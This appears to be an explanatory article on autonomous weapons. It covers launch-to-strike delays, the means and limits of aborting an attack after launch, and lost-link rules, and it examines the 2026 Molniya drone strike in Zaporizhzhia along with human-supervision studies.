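# Delayed Use of Force by Autonomous Weapons and the Ability to Call Off an Attack

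## What separates the launch of an autonomous weapon from its use of force?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some of these weapons strike within seconds. Others fly, drift or wait for hours, days or longer before they select a particular target. Between launch and strike, the facts that justified the launch may change, and people may be able to call off the attack. Their ability to do so depends on the weapon's design, the radio link and how soon anyone learns of the change. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about whether people ought to have that ability.

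Such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition (an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area before attacking).

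Governments have debated restrictions on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the talks presented the text the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute deletions. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also called the result "significantly watered down", though it counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

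An autonomous weapon selects a target by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, a stored description of a kind of target. It attacks if they match and it is within the area and period its user has set. The word "select" can therefore mislead, because it suggests deliberation. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a person with an ordinary weapon attacks a specific armoured vehicle, at a specific street corner, now, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon specifies armoured vehicles that fit a technical signature, somewhere within a given number of square kilometres, at some point in the next given number of minutes or hours.

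### From the decision to the strike

An attack of this kind involves six events. First, a commander decides to attack. A crew then launches the weapon, so that the vehicle or munition leaves human hands. Activation happens at launch or later, and from then on the system needs no further human action to select and strike a target. The weapon then selects a particular target. Next, it passes the point of no return, the last moment at which an abort command can still prevent the strike. Finally, it strikes, applying force to a particular person or object.

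In a hypothetical attack, a commander decides at dawn to suppress the air defences in a valley, and a crew launches a radar-destroying drone from a truck. The drone flies for forty minutes with its seeker off. It is activated when it crosses a line on the map and the seeker turns on. It then circles for two hours until a radar starts to transmit and the signal matches the target profile. The drone dives, and in the last few seconds before impact no command could arrive in time to stop it.

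The point of no return can come before or after target selection. If the drone has no radio receiver and nobody can shoot it down, that point is the launch, hours before there is a particular target. With a good radio link, it may come in the last moments of the dive.

Most of this sequence applies to weapons that nobody would call autonomous, and a comparison shows how far the delays differ.

| Weapon | Who or what settles on the particular target | Typical time from launch to strike |
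|---|---|---|
| Rifle shot | The shooter, before firing | Under a second |
| Artillery shell | The gun crew or an observer, before firing | Tens of seconds to about two minutes |
| Cruise missile | Planners, before launch | Minutes to a few hours |
| Loitering munition | An operator during the flight, or the weapon by matching a profile | Minutes to several hours |
| Sea mine | The mine's sensors, when a ship passes | Days to years, or never |
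| Armed autonomous submarine | An operator by message, or the vessel by matching a profile | Days to months |

These orders of magnitude follow from speed, range and endurance. A rifle bullet covers 300 metres in less than half a second. A shell takes about a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away, and a cruise missile flying at 850 kilometres an hour takes nearly two hours to cover 1,500 kilometres. The figure for the submarine is the least certain because it is based on endurance alone. The nearest comparison is a surface vessel, the US Navy's prototype Sea Hunter, which Klare (2023) described as able to cross open seas without a crew for months.

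Whether a delay has a known end matters more than its length, and the table doesn't show this. A gun crew knows how long its shell will be in the air, but the delay after laying a mine is both long and open-ended because nobody who lays one knows when a ship will pass.

### Who picks the target, and when

Long delay and autonomy are separate properties, and three arrangements that people often run together show why.

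In one kind of delay, a human picks the target before launch and the delay is only the weapon's travel time. The cruise missile is the standard case. The ICRC notes that it may travel far, with a significant delay before impact, and still hit a specific target at a specific time; some models can also be deactivated on the way. Homing missiles also fit this category. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that militaries had used "fire and forget" weapons for over 70 years. The crew gives up control at release, but the missile's seeker covers only a narrow field and the missile has little ability to wait around and search, so in practice it attacks what the crew aimed it at.

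In another arrangement, a human launches the weapon first and decides on force later. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, but its operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. Launching the drone therefore doesn't commit anyone to a strike. The drone may spend an hour in the air, but the time between the last human decision and the explosion can be just seconds, and that interval is the relevant one for most moral and legal purposes.

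In the remaining arrangement, which defines autonomous weapons, a human launches the weapon with a target profile and the machine picks the particular target later. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, identify the core problem as the user not knowing or choosing the specific target, or the timing or location of the resulting force, because the environment triggers the weapon. The UN negotiators, in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The technology can also be simple. The US military's law of war manual, which the ICRC quotes, calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

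CNAS listed reasons militaries have to want autonomous weapons. Some incoming attacks leave no time for a human decision, and militaries fear that rivals will build such weapons first. An unmanned vehicle that hunts moving targets under water or through heavy jamming may also be unable to contact a human operator.

Delay can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to its software. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and it gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of such a group. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or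 may not have belonged to the formation, no human has clearly selected the targets, and the delay may have made the swarm an autonomous weapon even though nobody decided to use one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject describe the human role by its position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself unless a person vetoes the strike. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after the weapon is activated.

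CNAS recommended asking about these positions separately for each task. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop for choosing the target but out of the loop for steering the missile. Likewise, who picks the target is separate from whether anyone can stop the strike. Humans may be unable to stop a cruise missile after launch even if they chose its target carefully, whereas an autonomous munition may accept an abort command until just before impact.

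The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still autonomous. Horowitz (2025) observed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that US diplomats have described as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting.

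A human supervisor "on the loop" can stop an autonomous weapon only if they can reach it, through a communications link or in person. According to CNAS, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes in 2015, mostly to shoot down rockets and missiles. Operators have physical access to these systems and can disable them by hand if a command to cease fire has no effect. The supervisor of a drone 100 kilometres away cannot do this, and so cannot intervene if the radio link fails.

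### Ways to call off an attack

Aborting means stopping a strike after launch, and designers can provide for it in four ways. Recall brings the weapon back, which requires a vehicle that can land and enough fuel for the return. Diversion sends it somewhere else, such as a holding area or the open sea. Disarming makes the warhead safe while the weapon keeps moving, so it may still hit something at speed, and the enemy may recover it intact. Self-destruction ends the threat permanently but drops debris on whatever is below. Fewer options remain as the weapon nears its target. All four may be possible ten minutes away, but perhaps only disarming or self-destruction in the final dive. If none of these works, the side that launched the weapon can try to shoot it down.

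Some weapons also shut down without any command. The GGE on LAWS draft asked states to ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. The "or" would let a state rely on a timer alone, but a timer set for six hours would not protect civilians who arrive at hour two.

### Reasons to stop

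Reasons to abort an attack can be purely military, but the most important come from the principles of just conduct in war. These are ethical principles that also appear in law, mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

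The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so applying the rule takes judgement.

Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

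All three duties depend on facts that can change after launch. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of a house that stops being a military objective once enemy forces no longer use it, and of civilians who move close to a previously isolated target. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and so about which of these duties apply during a long flight.

### Two clocks

During the delay between an autonomous weapon's launch and its use of force, the facts can change and people can react. A longer delay does not necessarily increase both, so a slower weapon may not give people more chance to correct a mistake.

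If people can reach the weapon throughout, the abort window is *P* − *L*, where *L* is the time at which they learn of a reason to abort and *P* is the point of no return. If *L* falls after *P*, there is no window. This formula does not include the total delay between launch and use of force. A longer flight always gives the facts more time to change, but it widens the window only if people learn of the change early enough.

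Suppose a crew launches a munition at noon against a fuel depot. It will strike at 14:00, and a command can stop it until ten seconds before impact. At 13:30 a column of refugees halts beside the depot. If a second drone shows them to the crew at 13:35, the crew has almost 25 minutes to decide and send the command. If the report arrives at 14:05, the crew never had a chance to spare the refugees, although they were there for half an hour before the strike and a command could have stopped the munition for nearly all of that time. If the column instead halts five seconds before impact, even perfect surveillance can't help, because it is too late for a command to stop the munition.

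This is harder when a weapon picks its own target, because the crew cannot know which place to watch until it has chosen. A munition might search 50 square kilometres for two hours, match a truck to its target profile and hit it eight seconds later. Anyone who wanted to check that truck and the people around it would have only those eight seconds.

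## What has to work for an attack to be called off after launch?

Calling off an attack after launch takes five steps. Someone has to notice that the facts have changed, and someone with authority over the attack has to decide to stop it. The crew then sends a command, the weapon receives and authenticates it, and the weapon breaks off without doing comparable harm somewhere else. If one step fails, the strike goes ahead, as when the radio works but the crew never hears that there are refugees beside the fuel depot they are attacking.

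The weapon must also accept the abort command as genuine, which is the easiest step to overlook. If a weapon obeyed every abort command it received, the enemy could defeat it by sending one. Designers therefore make the weapon check each command cryptographically, but the check can also reject a genuine command that arrives garbled or with the wrong key. Militaries that would rather have no abort channel have a reasonable argument, because an enemy may learn to use any such channel, and leaving out the receiver removes that risk.

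### How the chances combine

Suppose that when circumstances change after launch, the crew learns of it in time in 60% of cases. In 80% of those cases it decides to abort and sends the command, and in 70% of those the weapon receives, accepts and carries out the command. The chance of a successful abort is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, even though each step usually works. Each additional step that can fail lowers the chance further. Even if each step works 90% of the time, a sequence of five succeeds only about 59% of the time.

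These percentages are invented, but multiplying them is correct as long as each one is the chance that a step works given that the earlier steps have worked. Engineers are more likely to have a separate failure rate for each part, and multiplying the corresponding success rates is correct only if the parts fail independently, which they often don't.

Dependence between steps can raise the chance that an attack is called off. If one radio link carries both the weapon's video to the crew and the crew's commands to the weapon, it might work 60% of the time. Treating the two directions as independent gives a 36% chance that both work. The true figure is closer to 60%, because a crew that has just seen the refugees through that link probably still has the link. Dependence also makes backups less useful. Two radios that each fail 30% of the time would both fail 9% of the time if they were independent,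 but 30% of the time if the same jammer always blocks both.

A more worrying dependence is between the need for an abort and the ability to carry it out. Suppose half of all flights meet jamming, and the link works on 90% of flights without jamming and 30% of jammed ones, for an average of 60%. Jamming tends to occur during heavy fighting, which is also when civilians tend to flee and soldiers to surrender. If 80% of the reasons to abort arise on jammed flights, the link works in only 42% of the cases where an abort is needed (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). An average over all flights would therefore overstate how often needed aborts work.

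### Why hours in the air may not help

The steps also have to fit into the time available. In a hypothetical example, a weapon flies at 50 metres per second and an abort takes 50 seconds: 20 to notice that something is wrong at the target, 15 to decide, 5 to get the command to the weapon, and 10 for the weapon to turn away.

If the crew knows the target when the weapon is 3 kilometres away, there are 60 seconds until impact and the abort succeeds with 10 seconds to spare. If the machine selects its target only 1 kilometre out, there are 20 seconds, and the weapon hits just as the crew notices the problem. The time the weapon has already spent in the air, whether two minutes or ten hours, does not change either outcome.

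In general, the distance at which the crew learns which target the weapon has selected has to be at least the weapon's speed multiplied by the time an abort takes, which here is 2,500 metres. For 1 kilometre to be enough, the crew would have to finish the whole abort in 20 seconds, or the weapon would have to slow to 20 metres per second. The weapon could instead select a target and then circle for a minute before attacking, though this gives the target a minute to move away or shoot. The estimate of 50 seconds assumes that the crew is alert and doesn't hesitate or defer to the machine.

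A flight of several hours gives the crew more time to call off an attack when the reason to stop applies to every possible target. For example, a crew that hears of a ceasefire can recall the weapon at any point in the flight if they have a communications link to it.

A drone can realistically select its target late in its flight. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, explained in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* that someone can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. The drone then cannot select a target until its camera is close enough to recognize a warehouse. The final run is also often short when a person chooses the target. Janes reported that Ukrainian operators of drones with automatic guidance typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres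 away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. At 50 metres per second, this leaves 10 to 20 seconds before impact. The operator has looked at the target but cannot count on being able to stop the drone afterwards.

### Why crews lose contact

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the weapon's receiver uses, and it is usually much closer to the weapon than the crew is. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the crew is 40 kilometres from the weapon and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer's signal arrives 1,600 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency partly offset this advantage, but jamming gets worse as the weapon nears a defended target, which is also when its camera shows the crew the most.

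Distance can break the link even without jamming, because the horizon blocks the signal. Over flat ground, a crew with a ten-metre mast has a line of sight to a drone 40 kilometres away only while the drone stays above roughly 43 metres. When the drone dives, it loses contact just before impact. A relay aircraft or a satellite solves this, but it costs far more than a cheap drone and gives the enemy something else to attack.

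Radio hardly works under water. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, explains that only very low frequencies penetrate seawater, and that they require antennas from several kilometres to several thousand kilometres long, which small vessels cannot carry. Sound travels much further, but it bends on the way and carries little data. It is also slower than radio: at about 1,500 metres per second, a command from 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to arrive.

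Finally, a weapon that depends on surprise may deliberately keep radio silence, because transmitting can give away its position. It can still receive an abort command, but it cannot use its radio to send its crew a picture of what it is about to hit. The crew may therefore be able to call off the attack because of a ceasefire or a report from another drone, but not because of something that only the weapon's own camera could show.

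### What a weapon does when it loses contact

A weapon's receiver picks up no command when the crew is content to let the strike go ahead, and also when jamming blocks the crew's abort commands. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when it receives no command, a choice called the lost-link rule. The weapon can return, wait, destroy itself or continue.

Returning does the least harm to people near the target, and its disadvantages fall mostly on the side that launched the weapon. That side loses the attack, the enemy may follow the weapon back to its crew, and the crew has to receive an armed weapon that may be damaged. Turning back can also harm civilians. If the target was a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, people in the town may die as a result. Many cheap drones cannot return.

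A weapon that loses contact can wait, usually by circling until contact resumes. This suits short interruptions, but fuel limits how long the weapon can wait, and the enemy can shoot at it in the meantime. The facts also keep changing, and a launch decision that was one hour old when contact failed may be two hours old when the weapon attacks. Designers still need another rule for what the weapon does when fuel runs low.

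Self-destruction makes more sense over open sea than over a city, where debris could hit people. Militaries also have reasons to install it besides calling off attacks. Furgolle expects navies to equip underwater drones for recovery or self-destruction so that a disabled one does not endanger shipping or fall into enemy hands. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), an autonomous Russian drone that Ukraine shot down had a separate circuit to detonate it when someone opened the top cover. Such a circuit protects the drone's secrets but also endangers anyone who finds it.

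Continuing the attack is the only rule that lets a weapon strike after it loses contact with its operator. Russia has moved towards this rule with the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone. Kohanets, in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, describes a version whose camera locks on to a target and guides the drone to it automatically. If a person chose that target before the signal failed, continuing is much like firing an ordinary homing missile. If the drone keeps searching by itself, it can attack a target that no person has looked at.

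The military case for continuing after losing contact is strong, because under the other rules the enemy can defeat an attack by jamming it. Suppose that a force launches 1,000 weapons, half of them lose contact, and there is a reason to call off 2% of those attacks. If the weapons continue, they carry out 10 strikes that someone should have stopped. Returning prevents those 10 strikes but also loses 490 attacks that nobody had a reason to stop. Which is worse depends on what the 490 would have achieved and how many people the 10 would have killed. It also depends on the 2% figure, which could be far too high for attacks on warships in mid-ocean and far too low for attacks on trucks in a city. A single rule for every mission is therefore hard to defend. A designer could, for example, make a weapon return if it loses contact before a person has confirmed the target, and continue only if it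 loses contact afterwards.

### Submarines and the cost of asking permission

Lost-link rules are designed for vehicles that are normally in contact, but submarines are usually out of contact. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas 2016) examines what this means for armed vessels without crews. Sparrow, a philosopher, doubts that autonomous weapons can make the necessary judgements, while Lucas, a military ethicist, is less pessimistic.

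Sparrow and Lucas considered a compromise that engineers call supervised autonomy. The vessel would attack by itself in clear cases, but would request a person's approval whenever the risk of hitting an illegitimate target passed a set threshold. Estimating this risk may be no easier than identifying the target. A submarine that transmits a request may also reveal its position, and much of its military value lies in being hard to find. Sparrow and Lucas thought supervision might work against an enemy with poor technology but was unlikely to appeal to navies in the longer term.

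The submarine may still have to ask a person before it attacks. The rules of naval warfare require "all feasible measures" to find out whether an area contains anything other than military objectives, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the people taking those measures. The captain of a crewed submarine can reasonably refuse to surface for a better look if the crew might die. An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to protect, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that it may have to take precautions that would be too much to ask of a crew: dropping sensor buoys, using active sonar (which sends out sound that an enemy can hear), surfacing, or waiting for a person to authorize the attack. The strongest version of their argument implies that fully autonomous attacks at sea are unethical.

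They offer two replies. The first is that a precaution is not feasible if it would probably get a militarily useful vessel destroyed. The second is that friendly forces may depend on the vessel. If it is protecting a convoy, its loss could kill sailors even though nobody was aboard. The first reply would let a navy accept a greater risk to civilians to save a machine. The second is better because it weighs that risk against other lives, but it applies only when someone's safety depends on the vessel.

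Ten years later, the physical obstacles are the same. Furgolle describes communications as a severe limit on underwater drones and lists the usual workarounds: a floating buoy, a telescopic mast, or an antenna towed at shallow depth. None of them suits a small vessel particularly well. A vessel has to be small to be stealthy, but good communications require a substantial payload, so navies face a conflict between stealth and communication when they choose the size of the hull as well as when they decide whether to transmit. Furgolle still considers communication essential for military use, partly because commanders need to give new instructions when circumstances change during a mission. The conflict is mostly a problem for the future, because most underwater drones still follow a programme and navies mainly use them for surveillance and for dealing with mines.

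Computing has improved more than communications have. A drone can now classify a sonar contact and send the result through the water as a short text message. This makes it easier to request permission, but a supervisor who receives the word "frigate" has to rely on the drone's classification without seeing the evidence for it. An enemy with underwater microphones may also hear the message.

Speed is less of a problem underwater than in the air. Furgolle says underwater drones usually cruise at 5 to 10 knots. At 10 knots, a drone takes more than three minutes to cover a kilometre, which would leave ample time for a 50-second abort if the command got through. Once the drone fires a torpedo, the crew has much less time.

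A navy could also have its vessels receive messages but never transmit. Crewed missile submarines already work roughly like this, picking up broadcast orders on towed antennas while staying silent. An uncrewed vessel that did the same could receive word that a war had ended, though it would have to stay fairly near the surface. Its commanders still could not check a particular target, because the vessel would send nothing back.

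Sparrow and Lucas also mention that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" to signal to any autonomous weapon nearby that the ship has given up. This would bypass the commanders and remove several steps from the chain, since the people with the most reason to stop the attack would send the signal themselves. It would work only if rival navies agreed on a signal and had some way to deal with ships that faked it.

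### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, announced two deaths and nine injuries, according to Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. He said nothing about autonomy. The death toll later rose to three, and The Insider named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

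Three days before the strike, Ukrainian official Beskrestnov announced that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniya drones on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). The day after the strike, he told Radio NV that these drones had no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation, so jamming had no effect on them, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He was describing this type of drone, not the particular one that hit Zaporizhzhia.

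The claim about that drone came on 24 August, when The New York Times published the conclusions of Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence in detail. Investigators found drones with cameras but no antennas. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module they examined was unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone could recognize and attack. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

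Some of the physical evidence comes from other drones. The newspaper's reporters saw two that had failed to explode and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, according to The Insider. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to Meduza's summary, officials examined the computer from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but The Insider's summary describes the modules as coming from other Russian drones.

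That nobody was controlling the drone is an inference, but a fairly strong one. Missing antennas and radio silence would also fit a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which Russia was testing on the Molniya at the time, but the reported findings do not include a cable. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reasoned similarly about Russia's V2U in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, citing missing communications parts, a capable computer and the way the drones behaved in flight.

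The evidence that the drone chose its own target is weaker. Its code can show what it was able to attack, but not what it selected that afternoon. According to the experts in ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, people programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and it then picked an exact aim point by itself, "probably" propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded before reaching that point. The three people therefore died because of a navigation failure, and nothing in these accounts shows that the software had selected them.

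Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts "believe" these were the first Russian killings of this kind. By October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) stated without qualification that analysis of the wreckage had shown the drone chose its own target.

If the drone had no receiver, its operators could not recall it under either account, whether its software was looking for propane tanks or steering towards a fixed point. Even with a receiver, the attack might have gone ahead, because the operators would have had to want to stop it, and they had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. In practice only the defenders could stop the drone, by shooting it down. Euromaidan Press reported that within days of the strike, Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down an autonomous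 Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, the first confirmed case.

Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a 2024 attack near Bakhmut by ten quadcopters with no connection to their operators. His account is the only evidence for it. The operators had no video and had to send other drones afterwards to learn that they had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Even if they could have sent an abort command, they could not have seen a reason to do so. Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage.

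### Weapons that crews can redirect

The closest comparison is the ordinary Molniya, which, as Euromaidan Press notes, has an operator and a radio link. The operator can steer it away from a target as long as the link holds, but Ukrainian jammers can break that link. Russia prevented the jamming by removing the antenna, but this also left it unable to redirect the drone after launch.

A drone that navigates by camera does not need a radio to reach its target, so it could carry a receiver only for abort commands. If the enemy jammed the receiver, the drone could not be called off but would still fly on to its target. The receiver would not trigger a drone detector because it never transmits. It would add a little expense and weight, and the enemy might learn to forge the abort command.

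Other weapons are designed so that an operator can abort an attack after launch. AeroVironment, the US maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator, who watches live video from the munition, break off the attack shortly before impact and then choose another target. The US Navy can send its Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile new target coordinates by satellite during flight. Both weapons need a working radio link for this, so jamming could prevent it.

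A fibre-optic cable would keep the operator in contact without radio. The fibre-optic Molniya would emit no radio signal and be immune to jamming, so the operator could watch and steer it without revealing it. But the cable limits how far the drone can fly, and if the cable snags or breaks, what the drone does next depends on its lost-link rule.

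## Do people who can abort an attack do so in time?

A working link lets someone stop a strike only if they notice the problem and act before the point of no return. The evidence suggests that people often fail to do this in time, especially when they are supervising several weapons, when they cannot check for themselves whether the machine is right, or when the strike goes ahead unless they object. Most of this evidence comes from simulations and from air defence, where people may have a minute or less to act. There is much less evidence about people who have longer, such as an operator who watches a drone circle for an hour.

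### Launching first and deciding later

Some weapons allow a commander to launch before deciding whether to use force. Suppose a rocket crew may be hiding in a barn 20 minutes' flight away and will probably leave within half an hour. If nobody can redirect the missile after launch, the commander has 10 minutes to decide. If the missile can circle and wait, the commander can launch immediately and use the full 30 minutes to find out who is in the barn before deciding whether to strike.

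Extra time can change the outcome. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The Patriot system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The US Navy's redirectable Tomahawk cruise missile can give people this extra time. The navy received it in 2004 (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018, *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet*). In a 2015 test described in Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, a Tomahawk took a photograph, sent it to headquarters by satellite and circled until it received instructions. The test showed that the missile can circle while people decide what to do, but not whether the extra time improves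 their decisions.

Launching a munition before deciding whether to attack can also make people more willing to strike, because a munition that cannot land is lost when its power runs out, even if they hold back. Suppose it costs $100,000, and a commander would not spend that much to attack a truck that may or may not be carrying ammunition. Once the munition is above the truck with five minutes of battery left, the money is gone either way, so even a rational, careful commander may now think the truck is worth attacking. A drone that can land and fly again removes most of this pressure, because the crew keeps it if they don't attack.

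Mary Cummings is an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she warned that weapons that people can redirect within minutes may become a "moral buffer" that lets operators kill without thinking enough about the consequences. She cited Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was somewhere else.

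Milgram's result is about distance, though, and people who plan an ordinary cruise missile strike are just as far from the target. An operator who watches live video of the barn may see more of the people inside than a planner who entered its coordinates the day before. The experiments therefore don't show that launching first makes people less careful. People may plausibly also feel pressure to use a weapon that is already in the air, but no experiment seems to have measured this.

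### Approving a strike and vetoing one

Whether a supervisor is in the loop (must approve a strike) or on it (can only veto one) matters most when the supervisor does nothing. A strike that needs approval then doesn't happen, but one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead, whether the supervisor looked carefully and agreed or was distracted or undecided.

In an invented example, a machine proposes 100 strikes, of which 10 are wrong. The supervisor catches half of the wrong strikes they examine in time and never rejects a justified one. The outcome depends on the rule and on how many proposals the supervisor examines in time.

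| Proposals examined in time | Rule | Justified strikes carried out | Wrong strikes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | Approval | 72 | 4 |
| 80 of 100 | Veto | 90 | 6 |
| 40 of 100 | Approval | 36 | 2 |
| 40 of 100 | Veto | 90 | 8 |

As the supervisor falls behind, a veto lets more wrong strikes through, while an approval rule lets fewer through but also blocks most of the justified ones. Blocking justified strikes is terrible if each "strike" is the interception of a missile heading for a city, but it matters far less if the targets are parked trucks that will still be there tomorrow.

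Requiring approval does not prevent wrong strikes that the supervisor examines and accepts. On this point, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the Geneva talks, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises a similar worry that, if an escort drone's software rapidly lists targets, the rushed fighter pilot commanding it might overlook a civilian aircraft on the list. This is a prediction about weapons that are still new, and no one has measured it.

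A weapon can also combine the two rules. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, designers should make a weapon ask for more input or end the attack if it cannot complete the attack in line with its operator's intentions. The weakness, as with supervised autonomy for submarines, is that the weapon has to be able to recognize a doubtful case.

### Supervising several missiles at once

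Before the redirectable Tomahawk entered service, Cummings built a simulation of its control station and tested 42 US Navy personnel on it. One of its two screens showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other helped the operator choose new targets and displayed instant messages. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and had to redirect some of them as circumstances changed. Their performance dropped significantly when they supervised 16.

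The instant messages were meant to measure people's spare attention. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reported that many people answered all of their messages before dealing with an urgent missile task, although she had repeatedly told them to put the missiles first and the messages last. She classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after the system notified them that a missile needed a new target. Chatty people scored worse overall, but the correlation was modest (about −0.29), came from an analysis she had not planned in advance, and doesn't prove that the messages caused the poor scores.

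Redirecting a missile is harder than aborting it because the operator also has to find another target, so the experiment may understate how quickly people could use a simple abort button. But the system also alerted participants when something needed their attention, which made their task easier. After a real launch, an operator may get no alert when civilians approach the target.

An operator who only has to veto attacks can still be overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, modelled how many drones one person can handle, including the time each drone waits while the operator works out what is going on. In their model of a highly automated system, where the operator steps in only for exceptions, these delays cut the operator's capacity by 36%, from 11 drones to seven.

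These studies are about twenty years old, and software can now take over more of the work. The 2015 Tomahawk test also divided the work among controllers at several headquarters, who redirected missiles at the same time. More recent experiments have mostly examined instead whether people can disagree with a machine when they have time to think.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because it gave no warning. A supervisor who doesn't veto a bad strike may be making either error, having looked at the target and accepted the machine's assessment or never having looked because nothing seemed wrong.

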